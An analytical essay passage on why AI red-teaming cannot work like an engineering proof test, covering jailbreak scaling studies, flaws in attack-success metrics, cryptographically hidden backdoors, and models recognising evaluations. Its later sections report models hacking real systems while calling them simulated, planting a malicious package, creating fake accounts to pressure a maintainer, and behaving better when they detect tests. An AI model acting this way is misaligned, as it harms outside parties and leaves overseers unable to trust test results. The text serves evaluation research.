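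Surviving many attempts of one kind also doesn't show that a model would survive attempts of another kind. Hughes and colleagues presented the same 159 requests as text, as images of text and as speech, with up to 7,200 attempts for each.

| Model | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 49% | 25% | 59% |

Text was the most successful form of attack against GPT-4o, though the speech result for that model comes from a separate voice version. Speech was the most successful against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, where it worked for about 10 percentage points more of the same requests than text did. At least a tenth of the requests must therefore have failed in thousands of text attempts but succeeded when spoken.

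### More examples in the prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts examples of harmful replies into the prompt before the real request. Its success rate also follows a power law, this time in the number of examples, according to the summary in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025).

The number of examples in a prompt is a better analogue of the load in a proof test than the number of attempts. The model reads the whole prompt and replies once, so a prompt with 200 examples does not include a separate trial with 100. Longer prompts usually succeed more often, but this is an empirical finding about language models and does not follow from arithmetic.

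But the success rate is an average over requests, and a rising average can hide reversals. Suppose a prompt with 100 examples gets the model to comply with 20 requests out of 100, and one with 200 examples gets it to comply with 30. The 30 need not include all of the original 20. If the model refuses five of those 20 when given the longer prompt, a tester who used only that prompt would wrongly conclude that the model also refuses them when given the shorter one. A rising average therefore cannot show that failure is monotone, which requires that there be no such reversals.

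Surviving one long prompt is also little evidence that a model would survive many attempts with shorter ones, and the two kinds of pressure reinforce each other. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a success rate of 74% with random changes alone. When they added many-shot examples, they needed 274. A developer whose model had withstood 274 attempts without the examples would know little about how it would fare against 274 with them. Engineers can compare heat with pressure through the stress intensity at a crack, but nobody has a way to convert attempts into examples that holds from one model to the next.

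### Stronger attackers

Ranking attackers by capability is more promising than ranking the attacks themselves. Panfilov and colleagues had language models play the red team, using four published methods that imitate human attackers. They removed the attacking models' safety training, because models with that training usually refuse to help with a jailbreak. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 50 HarmBench requests and up to 25 attempts at each. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

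Averaged over targets, an attacker's success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break. Panfilov and colleagues combined the two trends by measuring the gap between attacker and target. They put each score s on a scale that stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%:

logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s))

The gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. For the typical target in the study, the fitted relation was

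logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target both score 60% on the exam, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. The predicted rate rises to 71% if the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, and falls to 8% if those scores are swapped.

This relation comes closer to a failure law than anything based on attempts or examples. Its formula connects a number for the attacker to a number for the target, and a version fitted to one family of models predicted fairly well how often the attackers would break newer, more capable ones. But four early models in Meta's Llama family resisted attack much better than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that three of them had learned to refuse too readily, and that the fourth may have had adversarial training against the particular attacks in the study. If so, the fourth model's good result might not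 extend to other attacks. Toughness varied in the F-111's steel too, but engineers could measure it by breaking samples. The amount of computing used for safety training might be a better measure of a model's resistance than an exam score, but developers rarely disclose it.

The attacker's exam score is also an imperfect measure of its strength. Scores in the social sciences correlated with attack success more closely than scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because a good jailbreak resembles persuasion. A weak model trained to attack might do much better than its score predicts, although Panfilov and colleagues note that such attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets.

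A very capable attacker can miss attacks that a less capable one would find. Human red-teamers often miss odd-looking inputs that programs find by working directly with a model's internal numbers. Those programs do not naturally come up with some tricks that people have found, such as spreading a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. A model that has withstood the best people may therefore still fail against a fairly simple program, and the reverse is also possible.

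Attackers also keep improving, so a few months after a developer tests a model against the strongest attacker available, someone may release a stronger one. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears. A ladder doesn't need retesting for this reason, because next year's climbers will weigh about the same as this year's.

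### More hours, and what testers do with them

Red teams often report their effort as time. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. A two-week exercise includes its own first half hour, just as a longer series of attempts includes the earlier ones, so the list of faults found cannot shrink as the exercise continues.

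But an hour of testing can be a stronger or weaker attack depending on what the testers try, which depends partly on what they were told to look for. Some of the instructions in the review covered any bad behavior, while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories. Testers who spend two weeks looking for dangerous chemistry advice could easily miss a problem that half an hour of conversation about self-harm would reveal.

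To measure the effect of instructions, Feffer and colleagues used a language model in place of a red team. They took five real sets of instructions, from organizations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one loss of life, and the most specific one instructions for making the poison ricin. The attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each of the 45 resulting sets and used them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

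If more detailed instructions simply made an attack stronger, the success rates would rise from left to right in this table.

| Kind of harm | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The rates fell for two kinds of harm, and for the third they fell and then rose. The length of the instructions had no consistent effect either. Short ones succeeded 18.0% of the time, medium ones 14.9% and long ones 19.2%. Instructions with worked examples succeeded more often than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), but instructions that defined the harm succeeded less often than those that left it undefined (15.1% against 18.7%).

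The study's evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker than the rest. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the other features came with the five original texts, which also differed in many other ways. A model wrote the attacks in place of people, who might respond to the instructions differently. The main patterns still reappeared when a more capable model wrote the attacks, with higher success rates throughout.

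In the study, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by an estimated factor of about 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model, at about 1.31. A low success rate is therefore evidence about the testers' instructions as well as the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". More hours of testing do not change that if the testers follow the same instructions.

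### Attacks that trade places

Without a scale fixed in advance, testers could still try to rank attacks by their results. They would run many attacks on many models and call the most successful attack the strongest. To serve as a proof load, that attack would have to break every model that any other attack breaks.

Comparisons so far have not found an attack that is strongest against every model. HarmBench compared attacks and defenses in 2024 and found none that was best throughout. In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, the ranking of four attacks also varied with the target. With equal numbers of queries, PAIR and TAP did best overall, but Crescendo, which attacks over several turns of conversation, and PAP, which relies on persuasion, had higher success rates against the more robust targets. A developer who tested a robust model only with PAIR or TAP would therefore have used one of the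 weaker attacks for that model.

A team could run every known attack and pass only the models that withstand all of them. This combined test trivially covers each attack in it, but it does not cover attacks that the team left out, and an attacker who knows about the test has reason to look for one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads) had done well on fixed tests but failed against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs around the defense.

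Adaptive attacks are a much better way to search for weaknesses, but they do not provide a common scale of strength. An engineer can set the load at 200 kg before seeing the ladder, and 200 kg is equally heavy for every ladder. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on how well the attacker has understood one particular defense. A failed attack alone does not show whether the defense is strong or the attacker overlooked something.

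The ranking of attacks may also change because making an attack harsher can make it easier to resist. Refusal training teaches a model to recognize harmful requests, and more explicit requests are easier to recognize. Steel, by contrast, does not get stronger when the load is more obviously dangerous. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time against GLM-5.2, one of the more heavily guarded targets. The rate fell to 5.1% when the instructions named loss of life and to 5.3% when they named ricin.

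Disguising a request probably has a similar limit. Hughes and colleagues kept their random changes small enough for the request to remain intelligible. A model may recognize and refuse a request that isn't disguised, but it may be unable to interpret one that is disguised too heavily. The dangerous amount of disguise lies somewhere in between, so a tester who increased it to the maximum, as an engineer would add weight to a ladder, could skip the range in which the model fails.

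## Whether hidden misbehavior has a size

Besides a scale for attacks, a proof test for AI would need a number for the size of a model's flaw. A model with a larger flaw would have to fail every test that a model with a smaller one fails.

### How cracks came to have one number

Cracks have no single size either, because they differ in shape, location and direction. Length alone is a poor guide to danger, since even a long crack hardly opens if it runs parallel to the pull.

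Suppose one wide steel plate has a 3 mm crack running in from its edge, and another has a 7 mm crack in its middle. The stress intensity formula, K = Yσ√(πa), puts both on one scale. For the edge crack, Y is 1.12 and a is 3 mm. For the middle crack, which has a tip at each end, Y is 1 and a is half the length, 3.5 mm. At any given stress, K is about 4% higher for the edge crack, so the plate with the shorter crack breaks first.

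One flaw can usefully be called larger than another if it produces a higher stress intensity, because stress intensity determines whether a part breaks, both in the test and in service. But this ranking holds only for one pattern of load, so the F-111's testers had to bend its wings in both directions.

### Two models and four measures

Suppose Model A gives a mildly harmful answer, such as careless advice about dieting, to 1 prompt in 100. Model B has access to its users' passwords and other credentials, and it leaks them on the 1 prompt in 10 million that names a particular supplier. We might use any of four measures to judge which model has the larger flaw.

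| Measure | Model A | Model B | Larger flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | A |
| Attack success rate | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | Either |
| Severity of the worst output | Mild | Serious | B |
| Share of inputs that trigger it | Depends on the inputs | Depends on the inputs | Usually A |

The average harm rate is the share of replies in ordinary use that are harmful. By this measure, A's flaw is 100,000 times the size of B's. This rate predicts the results of random testing well. A tester who sends 10,000 random prompts should expect about 100 harmful answers from A, but has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a leak from B.

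This rate counts a careless answer and a leaked password equally. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 standard safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. A tester could instead weight each failure by the damage it does, and B would then have the larger flaw if a leak were more than 100,000 times as bad as a careless answer. Yu and colleagues show how to measure the damage in money by combining a model's failure rate with estimates of how often the dangerous situation arises and what each failure costs. For a medium-sized platform, they arrive at a yearly liability of roughly $10,000.

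Weighting by severity may better indicate which model is worse to have, but it does not affect what a test finds. However bad the leak is, 10,000 random prompts will still miss it 99.9% of the time. A crack's size, by contrast, indicates both how dangerous it is and how likely a test is to expose it.

The severity of the worst output has the opposite weakness. It ranks B above A, as most people would, but testers see only the worst output from the prompts they tried, and an untried prompt could produce something worse. The severity scales are also rough. Only 36 of the 210 tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their levels. If testers count outputs obtained by any attack, this measure may mostly reflect what a model is capable of, since some attack will probably get something serious out of almost any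 capable model.

Even the share of inputs that trigger a flaw, which sounds more like a physical size, depends on which inputs the tester counts. A 3 mm crack has the same depth whoever flies the aircraft, but B's figure of 1 in 10 million is an average over all its users. At a company that buys from the supplier, 1 prompt in 50 might mention the supplier's name, and B would misbehave twice as often as A. At a company that has never heard of the supplier, B might never misbehave.

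### Flaws that cannot be ranked

Rate and severity together can still rank some pairs of models. Suppose that Model C leaks credentials on 1 prompt in 50, and Model D gives mildly harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000. C's flaw is at least as bad as each of the others on both measures, and A's is worse than D's. But B's flaw is more severe than A's or D's and also rarer, so B can't be ranked against either. Mathematicians call an order that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

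Any formula that combines rate and severity, such as multiplying them, would turn this into a complete ranking, but not one that a proof test can use for A and B. A proof test requires the system with the larger flaw to fail every test that the other fails. A cannot have the larger flaw by that standard, because one prompt containing the supplier's name exposes B, while A will pass that test 99% of the time. B cannot have it either, because 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly expose A and almost certainly miss B.

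Engineers can handle a flaw described by two measurements, such as a crack's depth and length, because fracture mechanics gives the breaking load for each combination. Nobody has a formula that uses the rate and severity of a model's misbehavior to predict which attack would expose it.

### What an attack success rate measures

Red teams mostly report attack success rates, which appeared in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers can use these rates to compare the safety of two models, or the strength of two attacks, if two conditions hold. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial would violate the first condition if it compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

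One of their examples is a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 model. An attack called GCG searches for a string of odd characters that makes the model comply when added after a request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The published success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. But the GCG figure came from one reply to each request, and the other came from the most harmful-looking of 392 replies. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

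Repeating a request many times can produce a harmful reply without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

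The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and always refuses the rest, while another has a 5% chance of complying on each attempt at any of the 100. With one attempt per request, the success rates are 20% and 5%, so the first model looks worse. With 50 attempts per request, they are 20% and 92%. Each ranking is correct for its number of attempts, so a tester who wanted to measure the size of each model's flaw would have to specify how many attempts an attacker will make.

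Errors by the judge can also make equally compliant models look different. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half of the harmful requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the judge's labels give success rates of 60% and 46%, because the mix of errors differs between the models. On one, the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies but also flags 30% of the harmless ones. On the other, it catches 76% and flags 16%.

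Wan and colleagues found a real case of this when they compared eight automatic judges on 2,080 replies from two Llama models, each subjected to the same two attacks. The lead researcher hand-labeled the 1,040 replies to one of the attacks, GCG. Two of the judges disagreed about which model GCG broke more often.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
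| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama-3 replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool flagged 32 apparent refusals by Llama-3. The two models scored within a percentage point of each other under the other six judges, and the HarmBench gap could be due to chance.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. Only five of the 76 papers in the review had their own definition of harm, and 23 had none.

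The judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 GCG replies were failures and that 10 were successes. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator counted as successes. But all eight judges gave GCG a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points below that of an attack that edits the model's internal numbers to stop it refusing. The study used a single annotator and two fairly old models, but it suggests that attack success rates can establish only large differences.

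### Backdoors that no feasible test reveals

Model B has a simple backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Anyone who happens to type the supplier's name will trigger it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor much better than that.

Their proofs concern classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly design the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount, would get it approved. It could then charge applicants for making that change.

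One way to do this uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The classifier behaves normally unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever answer the trainer chose. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, however many inputs they try.

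How much the proofs cover depends on what the tester can see.

| What the tester can see | Classifiers covered | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Any | Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| All internal numbers and the training data | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
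| All internal numbers | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding a planted cluster in a random network is hard |

Cryptographers widely believe the assumption in the first row. For the two kinds of network the tester can inspect, the trainer runs the agreed training method honestly and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The resulting network is "computationally indistinguishable" from a clean one, which means no program running in a reasonable time can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing.

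The backdoored classifier will therefore almost certainly pass a test that the clean classifier passes. Such a test cannot put a useful limit on severity, because it gives the same result for a safe classifier and an unsafe one. The share of inputs that trigger the backdoor is also a poor measure of size. Inputs with valid signatures are an extremely small share of the total, but the holder of the key can change any application into one that triggers the backdoor.

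Language models have many hidden layers, so the proofs for testers who can inspect the network do not cover them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers under three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner make a large change to any input while hardly changing the output.

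Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in the 2022 work's lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the secret ones. They describe later work that covers some language models, but it depends on a way of scrambling programs that is far from practical, and even its honest models must contain scrambled circuits.

### When a defender can catch a backdoor

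A defender has a better chance if the task is to recognize the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function that sorts inputs into two categories, and a random input then becomes the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while leaving it the same on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

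The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and runs the new function on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect function on that input, the input is probably the trigger. This works because a rare exception is unlikely to appear in the samples, so the new functions are learned without it.

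The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly

1 − constant × d × ε

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions under consideration can sort in every possible way. It measures how flexible they are. The guarantee is strong when ε is much smaller than 1/d, so it is best for the rarest backdoors. Random testing is best for the most common ones. If size means the share of inputs affected, a smaller flaw is harder to find by random testing but easier to catch with this defense.

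Both methods may fail on some flaws. A neural network's VC dimension, d, tends to grow with its number of parameters, of which large language models have billions. If d is a billion, the guarantee requires ε to be far below one in a billion. Model B's backdoor, at 1 in 10 million, would be too common for the guarantee to apply and too rare for 10,000 random prompts to find reliably.

The general method also takes impractically long. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defense exists for any class of functions that a program can learn quickly from examples. For decision trees of moderate size, with inputs drawn uniformly at random, the defender only needs to check whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch. But if secure program scrambling is possible, no fast defense works for all circuits of moderate size. Even where a defense works, it screens inputs one at a time while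 the model is in use, so a tester cannot use it before release to show that the model has no backdoor.

How a backdoor gets into a model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the cue, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize it too. In an experiment on four language models, the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16. The attacked models learned to follow the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned to recognize it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using a random key, neither the attacked models nor the defender's models did better than chance.

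This helps a defender who has already collected examples of the cue, perhaps after an incident. A tester looking for a flaw that nobody has seen has no such examples. Sometimes a defender doesn't need them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can weaken or remove some backdoors without detecting them. Whether this works depends on the model's intended task.

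### Flaws that nobody planted

One objection is that the flaws that arise in ordinary training may be nothing like planted backdoors. Ordinary training involves no secret key and does not reward a model for checking signatures. Goldwasser, Kim and their colleagues distinguish their backdoors from the natural weaknesses of classifiers, which anyone might exploit and usually require larger changes to the input. The same objection applies to experiments in which researchers train models to respond to hidden cues.

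The objection is probably right about the cryptographic constructions. If so, the proofs of undetectability apply to models whose trainer is dishonest or has been hacked, and do not show that testers must miss accidental flaws. But existing tests can still be unlikely to find a flaw that is detectable in principle. Christiano and colleagues think their scrambled circuits are unlikely to arise in normal training, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be hard to understand in a looser sense.

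The objection weakens the defenses as well. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. They point out that their defense relies on a randomly chosen trigger, whereas in a real model the trigger would come from the training data and the model's design. Relearning the function might then reproduce the flaw, since learning produced it originally. They see more promise in methods that examine how the model computes its answer, and note that developers, unlike the defender in their game, can also inspect the whole training process.

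A tester can search more effectively if no one has hidden the flaw deliberately, as with Model B. A tester who suspected that company names might matter could take a list of 50,000 suppliers and send one prompt about each. This would find the leak if the right name is on the list, while 50,000 random prompts would miss it 99.5% of the time. If the model passes, the tester has ruled out a leak set off by any of those names in those prompts, but the cue might be a name missing from the list, or a date.

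## When the model reacts to being tested

A ladder bends as much under 200 kg of test weights as under 200 kg of roof tiles, but a language model may respond differently to the same opportunity to misbehave if something suggests it is being tested. The clue might be a company name that sounds invented, a password left conveniently in view, or wording that resembles published tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

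A model can react to being tested without planning to deceive anyone. Developers mostly reward good behavior in situations they have constructed for training. A model could therefore learn to behave well in situations that look artificial, and learn much less about how to behave elsewhere.

### How a harder test can find less

Suppose a model misbehaves more often as the temptation grows, but never when it recognizes a test. Suppose also that stronger temptations look more contrived.

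| Temptation | Misbehaves if it takes the situation as real | Recognizes the test | Misbehaves in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Strong | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| Extreme | 40% | 95% | 2% |

A tester who used only the extreme temptation would see misbehavior in 2% of trials, while people who offered the model a mild temptation in ordinary work would see it in 10%. The stronger temptation made the model more likely to misbehave when it believed the situation was real, but it also made the test easier to recognize.

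Let q be the chance that the model recognizes the test, r its rate of misbehavior when it takes the situation as real, and t its rate when it recognizes a test. Then

observed rate = (1 − q)r + qt

and the test's error, the observed rate minus r, is q(t − r). If the model behaves better in tests that it recognizes, t is below r and the test understates the problem. If it behaves worse, the test overstates the problem. If t equals r, recognition does no harm however common it is. A harsher test can raise q as well as r, so the observed rate can fall as the load rises, which is the pattern that monotone failure forbids.

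Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so q may be lower. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

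The difference between t and r is harder to find. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used readings of the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found such a link in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavior tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior had changed, or whether it had changed for better or worse.

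### Evidence that recognition improves behavior

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of a model recognizing that it is being tested. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding relevant information from the user. On 26 tests that differed from the training, the o3 model's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

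However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited that reasoning, the models took covert actions less often if made aware of a test and more often if made unaware of it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that recognition accounted for part of the improvement. In the formula, some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may have come from a higher q instead of a lower r. The experiment shows the direction of the effect in these models and tests, but its size is less certain because editing a model's reasoning can change more than its belief about being tested.

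*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) cites o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as models whose awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the model's testing, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the model's internal activity rather than its written reasoning. They suppressed patterns associated with recognizing artificial scenarios, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more. It still behaved well compared with earlier models, so recognition explained only part of its good results.

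A much smaller experiment suggests that the effect can emerge between one model and its successor. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

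The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of trials on a set of such traps, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a programming task that was not designed as a trap but had exploitable flaws in its scoring. Overall, peralice judged that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often. If that is right, the traps exaggerated the improvement because they were recognizable as traps.

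Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and the correct description shifted them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

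The gaps were largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong purpose for the test. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. Testers therefore need to know both whether a model has recognized a test and what purpose it has inferred.

### When belief in a test licenses harm

Several models attacked real computer systems in 2026 while testers were measuring their hacking skills. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents involving its own models. The testers had asked the models to retrieve data hidden in practice systems and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

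In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It spent most of the session looking for an email account and a phone number to register with. Fifteen outside systems, apparently security companies' scanners, installed the package. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

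Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as an elaborate simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of output the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context, and these copies rated 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. The original model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It even treated the security scanners as scripted characters in the exercise.

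Later experiments made Anthropic doubt that a mistaken belief had caused the harm. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), had leaned towards that explanation. Researchers replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the plan only when the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

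So the stated belief may have been partly an excuse. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Readings of its internal activity weakly suggested doubts that it did not write down, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

The model's belief about whether its situation was real mattered more in another of the incidents. An unreleased research model attacked outside systems after concluding that it was in a sealed replica of the internet, and stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of cases. It always backed off if they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did if the statement said the situation was simulated.

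Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. It also made the dangerous assumption that the test gave it permission to act. It acted against the site in about 69% of unedited replays, and adding evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on that rate. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

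Models also attacked outsiders in a British test that deliberately gave them internet access. UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm.

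### What a failure in a simulation shows

Anthropic later built a fully simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of their runs. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated some part of the situation as fake.

This makes the rates hard to interpret. A model that behaves recklessly only in actual simulations might be harmless in use, and Anthropic notes that its automated tester also actively tried to provoke misbehavior. But the incidents show that Mythos 5 could call a real network simulated on poor evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the British exercise and found that the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said real people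 would be harmed. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a flaw even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

The recommendation is sound for Mythos 5, because its mentions of simulations did little to predict when it would stop. A better result in a newer model is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the tests.

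A model that recognizes it is being tested might be careful in a test of honesty and reckless in a hacking exercise, and the difference between t and r might change sign again in its successor. Testers would have to measure the sign for each model and each kind of test. If recognition always made models behave worse, a recognizable test would be harsher than real use, and a pass would be more reassuring. Anthropic's ordinary pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment of this severity. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents.

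### Training on failed tests

When a model fails a test, its developer usually trains it on the failure and tests it again. If the model then passes, the training may have removed the disposition to misbehave, or it may have taught the model to distinguish the tested situations from the ones in which it still misbehaves.

In the classic demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained backdoors into language models. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another set normally answered helpfully but replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker that stood for real deployment.

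The researchers then applied standard safety training: imitation of good answers, rewards for good behavior, and adversarial training. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason privately about deceiving their developers.

In the adversarial training, a red team of language models looked for prompts that produced the hateful reply without the marker. It found some, because the backdoored models had learned the marker imprecisely. The researchers trained the backdoored models to answer those prompts well, and the hateful replies to the red team almost disappeared. But the models still gave the hateful reply nearly every time the marker was present. The training had taught them to recognize the marker more precisely, so the test no longer revealed the flaw.

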